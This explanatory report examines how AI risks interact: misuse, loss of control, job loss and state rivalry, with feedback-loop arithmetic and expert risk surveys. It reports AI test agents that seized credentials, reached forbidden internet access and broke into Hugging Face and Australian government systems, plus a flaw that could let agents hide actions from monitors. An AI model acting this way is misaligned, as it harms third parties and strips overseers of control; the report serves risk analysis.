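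OpenAI then stopped the tests, so the failure was temporary and fell short of a full loss of control. The incident still gives some support to Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources. The agents' goal was to pass a test, but OpenAI found that some had abandoned their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might help the group.

The same models would probably have behaved better in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated the test with the settings of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. These findings are encouraging about the safeguards, but less encouraging about whether developers will use them when running their most capable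 models internally.

OpenAI's conclusions about its safeguards still need independent confirmation. Its agreement with METR limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt notes that the investigators did not check OpenAI's own report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and called for investigators to have the kind of access given to air-crash investigators.

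### What a capability test shows about both dangers

ExploitGym measures an ability that matters for both misuse and loss of control. A model that can find weaknesses in software could help a criminal attack a hospital, or could use those weaknesses itself to escape its developer's restrictions. Both dangers are smaller if the model gets a low score that reflects its real ability.

Capability contributes to both misuse and loss of control, but a high score on a capability test is not enough to establish either risk. Misuse also requires a person who wants to cause harm, access to the model and a way to make it cooperate. Loss of control also requires a model that tends to exceed its instructions and a developer that fails to contain it. A criminal's intentions are not evidence of the model's tendencies, so after the shared capability test the two risks need separate assessments.

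Safeguards may also work much better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A criminal who runs an open-source model on their own computers can leave out the monitoring and instructions that made OpenAI's models much safer in ordinary use. The intrusion was an accident, but it is therefore also a warning about deliberate attacks.

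This concern is growing with OpenAI's next model, Astra. In August, OpenAI wrote that its Astra-class models might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. The classification describes what Astra could do and does not mean that anyone had used it in an attack.

Testing for misuse can create a risk of losing control. A developer that tests a model with every safeguard on may underestimate what a criminal could do with it, but switching the safeguards off makes the system more dangerous to run. OpenAI's tests in July had this problem. Better isolation of the model during tests would let developers measure its dangerous abilities without putting other people's computers at risk.

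### When nobody knows who attacked

A cyberattack can also lead to conflict if the victim blames the wrong state. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company didn't know which model was behind the agent. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

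Five days of uncertainty between two companies did little damage, but the same uncertainty could be much more dangerous if the victim were a defence ministry in the middle of an international crisis. An accident like this could start a war only if a government noticed the attack, blamed another state and responded with force before anyone corrected the mistake. The Hugging Face case doesn't show how likely the last two steps are.

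Australia's experience shows that a government may not notice when an AI model breaches its systems. On 18 June, an OpenAI model being tested gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

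OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later revealed delays and worries within the government.

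The incident strained relations between Australia and OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, the government set up a task force, and officials began considering whether the company had broken Australian law. But Australia still wanted American AI companies to invest there, and the reports describe no retaliation against the United States.

Reporting on the two incidents mentions no escalation between states. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because governments often keep cyberattacks and their responses secret. Misattributed AI attacks could plausibly lead to war, but there is no documented case of this.

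The Medicare case also shows a limit of the channel that America and China have agreed to use for AI incidents. A government can't warn another about an accident it doesn't know has happened. If a company took twelve weeks to report that its agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, China might discover the intrusion first and assume that American intelligence was behind it. Requiring companies to report incidents quickly would make the channel more useful.

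The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that investigators are still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. The commission thinks AI could help design biological agents that existing methods can't trace to their source, but could also improve those methods.

### Whether incidents make developers more careful

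An incident can lower later risk by prompting precautions, but people should usually be more worried when they first hear of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's controls are equally likely to be strong or weak. Weak controls lead to a visible incident 80% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time. The chance of a later catastrophe is 10% with weak controls and 1% with strong ones. After an incident, the probability that the controls are weak rises from 50% to 80%, which raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5.5% to 8.2% before accounting for any new precautions.

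Before any incident, the estimated risk is 5.5%. After an incident, there is an 80% chance that the controls are weak, and the estimate rises to 8.2%. Precautions would have to cut the risk by a third to bring it back to 5.5%. The incident is still valuable as a warning, because without it a developer with weak controls might change nothing and continue to run a 10% risk.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had failed to act on several earlier signs. An internal team noticed the agents' message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed its tests after repairing the affected system. A larger response came only after another company was harmed.

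OpenAI then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Other changes had no end date. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

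These measures did not prevent another incident. In September, a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after what Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) describes as an 11-day suspension. By then it had barred internet access and used teams of AI agents to search its defences for weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

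On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A new procedure can therefore remain in place after a pause ends and still leave gaps.

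The value of a precaution depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, halving it for three months would reduce the risk over a decade by only about 0.1 percentage points. Halving it for the whole decade would reduce it by almost five points. A short pause can reduce risk for longer if developers use it to install better safeguards, so the number of weeks OpenAI paused training is a poor measure of what its pauses accomplished.

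By December 2026, the evidence pointed to brief pauses and somewhat longer-lasting changes in procedure. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI discovered the intrusion, too short a time to know whether the changes would last under commercial pressure. OpenAI adopted most of them voluntarily and could relax them, just as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Outside oversight could make the lessons of early incidents harder to forget. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so a log would also show whether incidents were becoming rarer or just attracting less attention. In October, Australia was considering mandatory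 reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome such a rule.

Governments sometimes act before a disaster. Britain has created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has also tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism. Waiting for a warning would be especially risky with biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be a catastrophe.

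## Whether many smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

Job loss, rivalry and misuse could each make a particular catastrophe more likely, such as a war or a loss of control. Kasirzadeh goes further and claims that smaller harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe even if nobody builds a superintelligence. If she is right, a government cannot safely wait to address the smaller harms until it has dealt with the extreme ones.

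### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) contrasts two ways AI might destroy humanity's future. One, the decisive hypothesis, is that AI could cause "abrupt large-scale events that lead to humanity's extinction" or to an "unrecoverable decline in its potential". The usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, and turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

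Under the accumulative hypothesis, the danger comes from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". These wear down society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

Kasirzadeh's argument has four steps. First, AI systems cause separate, local harms, such as a wave of layoffs or a run of cyberattacks. Second, the harms spread, because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another. Third, the harms reinforce each other. For example, governments that increase surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance, weakening democracy. Finally, society becomes so fragile that a shock it would once have survived pushes it past a threshold into sudden collapse.

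The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than Kasirzadeh's paper. Kulveit and colleagues note that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a "whimper" in which evolution gradually erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Their account of disempowerment does not depend on a triggering event either. Kasirzadeh adds the combination of growing fragility and a trigger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, has since adopted her distinction and lists mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative risks.

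In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives financial crises as a real example of this combination. Many connected banks become fragile together, and then something sets off the crisis, without any single bank having to set out to wreck the economy. For AI policy, she concludes that if AI stopped improving tomorrow, the risk of a takeover by superintelligence would disappear, but companies and governments could go on building today's systems into everything, and the accumulative risk could keep growing.

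The decisive and accumulative hypotheses can describe the same catastrophe. Vredenburgh gives nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk, while Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the gradual build-up of nuclear weapons. Both descriptions make sense, because states take decades to build a nuclear arsenal but could use it within an hour.

### Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

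By 2040, AI assistants help run homes, companies and cities. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. America and China lead separate economic blocs, each with its own technology and finance.

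An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have made them unwilling to trust anyone trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they were not built for. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

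The scenario makes the mechanism easy to picture, but it assumes severe harm in every area at once. For instance, the share of workers who lose their jobs is more than four times what Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace over a decade. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the whole sequence. She writes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that is not evidence that either is likely.

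Some events in the scenario could also cause a catastrophe on their own. If an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war killed everyone, that event would be the decisive cause, and the earlier harms would be risk factors in Ord's sense. The scenario would support the strongest form of the accumulative hypothesis only if it ended in permanent collapse without such an event.

### Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map

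Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had drawn a map of such connections in 2022. It starts from existing AI, runs through AI's effects on power and information, and ends at possible existential catastrophes. The main arrows are these:

| What AI affects | What might happen | What becomes more likely or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | An AI arms race | Advanced AI with the wrong goals; neglect of other dangers |
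| Relations between states | A great-power war | Nuclear and biological catastrophe |
| Relations between states and companies | Corporate lobbying and fights over regulation | Poor political decisions |
| Relations between states and citizens | AI surveillance | A lasting repressive regime |
| Social media | Misinformation and polarisation | Poor political decisions; biological and environmental catastrophe |
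| Biology, directly | Malicious design of pathogens | Biological catastrophe |
| The climate, directly | Carbon emissions from training AI | Environmental catastrophe |

Cybersecurity is a separate item on the map, and its only arrow leads to relations between states. If AI makes attacking computers easier than defending them, states will trust each other less. The arrows from social media are based on the COVID-19 pandemic, when false claims about vaccines spread online. Stopping a pandemic requires public cooperation, so people who distrust official advice can make an outbreak worse even if AI had no part in creating the virus.

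The map shows what affects what, but not by how much. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried counting arrows, and found that tension between states affected five of their six sources of existential risk while surveillance affected only one. They concluded that relations between states deserved particular attention, but called this highly uncertain. A count gives a trivial effect the same weight as a huge one. The arrow for carbon emissions, for example, would look the same whatever the amount emitted. It rests partly on an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, less than a hundred-millionth of what the world emits in a year. Developers now train much larger models.

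Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map omits job loss. They also chose to say little about AI's benefits, so the map cannot be used to judge whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. Its arrows run only from AI towards catastrophe, whereas Kasirzadeh's argument depends on feedback loops, in which the effects of a harm make that harm worse.

### How feedback multiplies a shock

Suppose that a shock sets off a chain of effects that eventually returns as a fraction, g, of the original. The returning harm goes round again and comes back smaller or larger by the same factor:

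total harm = shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = shock / (1 − g)

The total is twice the original shock when g is 0.5 and ten times when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the short form of the equation no longer applies, because each pass adds at least as much harm as the one before and the total grows without limit.

A small change in g matters most when g is already close to 1. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total, from ten times the shock to twenty. One way to make Kasirzadeh's "resilience" precise is to measure it by g, which rises as institutions get worse at absorbing harm. A shock that once did little damage then does a great deal. Her threshold would be the point where g reaches 1.

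Other loops shrink the shock. If layoffs lead voters to demand rules that prevent some later layoffs, g is negative. At g = −0.5, the total harm is two-thirds of the original shock. The values of g for separate loops that start from the same harm add up, so a reinforcing loop of 0.9 and a dampening one of −0.4 together give 0.5. The shock then doubles, but anyone who studied only the reinforcing loop would expect it to grow tenfold.

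The equation assumes that g is constant, but it rarely stays constant for long. Layoffs, for example, are limited by the number of jobs and usually stop far short of that limit. Sienicki and Sienicki note that reinforcing effects can remain bounded. They also discuss a model by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in which failures pass between two networks that depend on each other, making the pair more fragile than either network alone. Whether real power grids and communication systems behave this way depends on how they are connected and what backups they have.

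### A loop that starts and ends with job loss

The links between job loss, rivalry and weak oversight could form a loop of this kind:

```
job loss --> nationalism --> faster racing --> weaker oversight --> more job loss
```

The evidence for the arrows varies. In the table, "measured" means researchers have found the effect in data, "argued" means models or individual cases support it, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested.

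| Arrow | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss to nationalism | Measured, but not for AI | Industrial robots raised support for Donald Trump and for Europe's radical right |
| Nationalism to faster racing | Conjectured | Nationalist governments might race harder, or might restrict trade and leave AI alone |
| Faster racing to weaker oversight | Argued | Game models predict it, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
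| Weaker oversight to more job loss | Conjectured | Firms might automate faster with fewer checks, or accidents might put them off |

The last arrow is especially doubtful because "oversight" refers to developers' safety tests on their most powerful models when the subject is a race, but to checks on how firms use AI in the workplace when the subject is job loss. A developer could skip its tests without making any other firm automate faster, in which case the loop would break.

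A loop with four arrows also has to pass on most of the harm at each step to have much effect. If every arrow passed on half, only a sixteenth would return to the start, and the total harm would be 7% larger than the original harm. For g to reach 0.9, each arrow would have to pass on about 97%. However, a single arrow can amplify harm, as when one failure shuts down thousands of firms that use the same AI model.

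Many weak loops could also combine to have an effect that none would have alone. Sixteen separate loops that each returned a sixteenth of the original job losses would bring g to 1. This is the best mathematical case for Kasirzadeh's view that harms that look manageable one at a time may be dangerous together. But it would need evidence that such loops exist and that dampening loops do not cancel them, and no one has yet measured even one complete loop.

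### Why a collapse might be permanent

Even a g above 1 does not show that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a crisis that disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

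Her reply helps explain why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy shrank in 2020 and then grew again. Oil and food prices rose sharply in the same year as the 2008 financial crisis, and the world recovered from that combination too. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population eventually recovered.

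These recoveries are reassuring only up to a point. When one region collapsed in the past, people elsewhere could still trade with the survivors and pass on what they knew. A global collapse might leave nobody able to help. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences also warns of survivorship bias in *Why do we need social singularity?*, because people can look back on past dangers only if their societies survived them.

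Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of avoiding a permanent loss afterwards, which they call Q:

existential risk from the catastrophe = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

If a global collapse had a 10% chance and humanity had a 99% chance of recovering from it, the existential risk from collapse would be 0.1%. With a 50% chance of recovery, it would be 5%. Estimating this risk therefore requires estimating the chance of recovery as well as the chance of collapse. The risk of humans slowly losing influence without a collapse would add to this figure.

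Simulations do not yet show how likely people would be to recover from a collapse caused by AI. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and sometimes rebuild, but the modellers choose the depth of each collapse, the delay before recovery and the extent of the recovery. Such a model can therefore show only what would follow from a given rate of recovery.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society which has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later. Showing that a loss is permanent means explaining what would block every realistic way back. One possible obstacle is a loss of coordination, in which a country might still have engineers, spare parts and technical knowledge but no working government or communications to bring them together. This would slow recovery, but people in at least some places would probably organise themselves again over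 the following decades, and a recovered civilisation need not have the same institutions as today's.

Entrenched power is a better explanation, because somebody would be working to prevent recovery. The repressive regime on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map could use AI to find and stop its opponents for as long as the technology worked. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose the economic leverage needed to regain their influence. But AI surveillance and automated economies need electricity, chips and data centres. The blackouts and wars in Kasirzadeh's scenario would destroy much of that equipment, and so would remove the means of keeping people powerless.

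The accumulative hypothesis is therefore more convincing when the harms lead to a lasting concentration of power than when they lead to collapse. The first version depends less on a sudden trigger and is closer to gradual disempowerment than to the perfect storm scenario.

### Finding the threshold

Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to later work, but suggests that experts could estimate it from past trends, risk assessments and continuous monitoring. She also lists the search for early warning signs as an open problem.

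Accidents may come too late to serve as warnings of accumulative risk, although they may do so for other kinds of risk. The financial system is an example. Vredenburgh explains that decades of deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could still borrow from the others, so early failures were not serious enough to bring stricter rules. The system looked robust until reserves had fallen so far that it no longer was.

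Safety rules also tend to miss harms that build up slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, points out that repeated use of AI can do harm without any single event clearly breaking a safety requirement. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents would not cover small ones, however many occurred.

This makes the hypothesis difficult to test. Years without a collapse would not refute it, since fragility might be growing unnoticed. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that nobody could track so many small effects in practice. She answers that the world really is this complicated and that a realistic model would help people decide what to monitor, but the objection holds until someone builds a system to do the monitoring.

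The narrower claim that organisations become less resilient as they rely more on AI would be easier to check. There are reasons to suspect this. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warned, from expert opinion rather than measurement, that farmers who depend too heavily on one technique become less resilient because they need a variety of crops and methods to fall back on.

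If the claim is right, failures at hospitals, banks and power companies that use a lot of AI should last longer and spread further than similar failures at those that use less. The gap should also widen over time, because many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If AI-dependent organisations kept recovering just as quickly, that would count against the claim.

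Regulators can test resilience without waiting for real failures. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh calls for similar methods to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day, with backups ready, to see whether the staff could cope. Repeated good results across many sectors would be much stronger evidence of resilience than a year without failures.

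### Whether societies adapt fast enough

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse. He doubts that AI would advance unopposed, pointing to past resistance. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike for rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union's welfare states and labour protections might absorb job losses better than America could. That would make countries less likely to collapse at the same time.

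The criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she argues that society's ability to correct itself shrinks as harms build up. But she does not explain why the harms would overwhelm reform, protest and regulation, which is the point in dispute.

Resistance does not guarantee safety either. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he thinks conflict over AI could turn violent. A revolt might stop a government from handing power to machines, or it might bring down a fragile state.

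A loop's speed matters as well as its strength. If a loop takes two years to complete and g is 0.9, a shock needs 42 years to reach 90% of its final size, which would give voters and governments many chances to act. If automated trading systems complete the same loop in seconds, the damage may be done before people can respond. Societies are therefore best placed to adapt to slow, visible harms, such as young people's difficulty finding work. The gradual loss of backup skills, or growing reliance on the same few AI models, may go unnoticed until something fails.

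Even a government that sees the danger may find no single decision worth stopping. Many regulators follow a precautionary principle, under which they avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that the result depends on whether they assess decisions one at a time or together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 uses of AI independently adds a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator who assesses them one at a time may reasonably approve every one, because each has clear benefits and almost no risk. Together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will assess such decisions together, given the record on climate change.

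## What current risk assessments say about interactions

Most published risk assessments rate job loss, geopolitical rivalry, misuse and loss of control separately. Several describe these dangers as connected, but hardly any estimate how much one changes the probability of another.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest recent comparisons of AI risks. It is a Delphi study, a survey repeated in rounds so that participants can read each other's anonymous answers and reasons and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

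For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would take no additional precautions against AI risks, and again on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the average probabilities they gave to catastrophic harm from four of the risks:

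| Risk | No additional precautions (95% interval) | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or cyber-offence | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of experts. They overlap so much that the study doesn't establish which of the four risks is the worst. They also don't measure whether the experts as a group are right.

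Without additional precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five still did with them. One of the five was inequality and unemployment, the category closest to job disruption, at 11%. Misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, fell to 9%. Because of how the study defines catastrophe, these two figures don't show that lost jobs are a slightly bigger danger than AI that escapes human control.

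### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and the experts could call an outcome catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. A wave of layoffs could cost that much without killing anyone, and the world would recover.

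Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts may also have pictured different kinds of harm for different risks, and found it easier to imagine a cyberattack crossing a threshold than a slow social change. The 11% for unemployment and the 9% for misalignment may therefore describe disasters of very different sizes, and neither is an estimate of existential risk.

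According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in forecasting tournaments that defined an AI catastrophe as about 800 million deaths put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These figures don't contradict the Delphi study, because it used a lower threshold and would count a disaster that killed two million people.

This panel may also have been inclined to give high estimates. Some members volunteered through a public form, and only 20% of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues took part. People worried about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. Experts also rated their own specialities, and earlier research has found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. However, the panel finished eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its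 estimates for dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks do not reflect that incident.

The fall in risk between the two scenarios is harder to interpret than the risks themselves. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" precautions short, so one expert might have imagined an international treaty and another a few more safety tests. They did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. The estimated risk from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, the largest proportional drop in the table, but this doesn't show that it is the easiest risk to reduce.

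The scenario also applied precautions to every risk at once. If states and companies raced less, developers might have more time to test their models, which would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities too. Part of the fall from 21.5% to 12% could therefore come from a slower race, and part from precautions aimed at dangerous capabilities. To separate the two effects, the survey would have needed a third scenario in which only the race slowed.

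### Why 18 risks of 10% do not give a total

Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against combining the 18 risks into one number, because they did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe and the outcomes are probably correlated. In a simplified case where each risk has exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85% if the risks are independent and 10% if they always occur together.

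If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If the catastrophes always happened together, that chance would be 10%. The average number of catastrophes would be 1.8 in both cases.

If the risks share a cause, the answer falls in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that governments fail to regulate AI. Each risk has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe if regulation fails and a 2% chance if it works. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 44%. If regulation failed, seven or eight catastrophes would happen on average, which would overwhelm a government that could cope with only one. All three versions fit the Delphi results equally well.

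Some of the correlation would arise because the categories overlap. A terrorist's use of AI to make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so almost any disaster caused by racing would also belong in another category. In Ord's terms, racing is a risk factor listed beside the catastrophes it contributes to. Even perfect estimates for each category would together count such disasters more than once.

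The count of 18 also depends on how the study divided risks into categories. If it had split weapons and cyberattacks into two risks, one or both might have fallen below 10%, although the danger would have been the same. Merging two risks of 8% each could have produced one above 10%. A regulator who acts only on risks above a threshold would therefore need to define the categories as carefully as the threshold.

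More analysis of the existing answers would not reveal how the risks interact. An expert who gives high figures for both unemployment and misalignment may believe that one causes the other, or may just be pessimistic in general. The same pattern across many experts would have the same weakness, because it would show only that the two beliefs tend to occur together.

The experts' written comments are more useful. They describe races and the advantage of moving first as conditions that enable the most severe risks. One expert wrote that AI failures in national security could set off "cascading geopolitical consequences". Saeri and colleagues also link the two groups that experts held most responsible for preventing harm: developers of general-purpose AI, and governments and other regulators. Competition rewards developers for cutting precautions and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules.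 A race could therefore weaken both protections at once, although a government might have hoped that one would make up for the failure of the other. This interaction is specific and plausible, but the study does not quantify it.

### How other assessments treat the links

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on one kind of risk at a time. Saeri and colleagues describe the report series as a catalogue of risks ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. The 2026 report discusses competition as an obstacle to managing several of these risks but doesn't estimate how much competition adds to any of them.

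The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* maps the links between risks as a network, based on a survey that asks experts and leaders which other risks each risk is likely to trigger. The thickness of each line shows how often people named that connection. If everyone thought that unemployment slightly increased political polarisation, that line would be thick even though the effect was small. The map also treats the harmful effects of AI as a single risk, so it can't show whether misuse makes loss of control more likely.

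In findings presented on 11 October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 experts, compared 17 threats by how many healthy years of life people could lose to each by 2100. People could lose about 10.4 billion to the malicious use of AI, roughly as many as to obesity or natural pandemics, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. The AI figure is much less certain than the one for obesity. No malicious AI attack has yet done global damage, and CNN reports "wide divergence" among the forecasters who worked with the commission.

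The commission's co-chair, Christopher Murray, said that all 17 threats were interconnected, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*. Some of the links have a clear direction. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* lists the use of nuclear weapons by AI as one way a nuclear war could start, and explains how such a war could cause famine in countries far from the fighting. The organisers' page, World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, describes obesity and poor mental health as making people more vulnerable to other threats, which would make them risk factors in Ord's sense.

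The commission's published estimates, however, cover one threat at a time. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission modelled a best and a worst case for each of the 17 threats. Press coverage gives no figure for how much one threat raises the risk from another.

The commission's category for AI includes both misuse and loss of control, so the figure of 10.4 billion years can't show how they affect each other. The report quoted by Common Dreams lists loss of control as a pathway under "malicious use", although an AI system could escape control without anyone intending harm.

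Unemployment isn't on the commission's list, though income inequality and conventional war are. According to an earlier CSIS podcast, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, each factor on the list was forecast to cause the loss of more than a billion life years. Such a minimum suits threats that cause harm directly, but it could exclude a condition that kills few people directly and makes several larger threats more likely, if the forecast doesn't include those indirect deaths.

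Official risk registers have a similar limitation. Touzet and colleagues describe how Britain's National Risk Register plots threats as varied as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood against impact. Such a grid makes threats easy to compare, but it gives each threat a single position and cannot show that the position would change if another threat came first.

AI developers usually assess dangerous abilities one threshold at a time. OpenAI, for instance, classified Astra as critical based on its cyber capabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios also tend to focus on a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely follow the whole chain from a model's abilities to the harm. Developers and researchers often quantify whatever they can already measure, when they should use scenarios to decide what needs measuring.

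Separate thresholds could miss a model whose abilities are dangerous only in combination. For example, a model that is fairly good at both breaking into computers and working for days without supervision might be dangerous even if it falls short of the threshold for each. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar argument about capability, autonomy and access to outside systems. They also object to combining all factors in one universal risk equation, because the importance of each factor depends on the route to catastrophe. They trace the direction of several routes but deliberately give no probabilities.

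Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to model complete scenarios, including how one event changes the probability of the next. Independent experts would audit the scenario models, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk that society had agreed to tolerate. This could bring interactions into decisions about whether to release an AI model. It would work less well for job loss or rivalry between states, because a single developer cannot observe or control most of the causes.

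The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to measuring these interactions. In one project, it brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and asked how their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 would change if particular events did or did not happen by 2030. One event was an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

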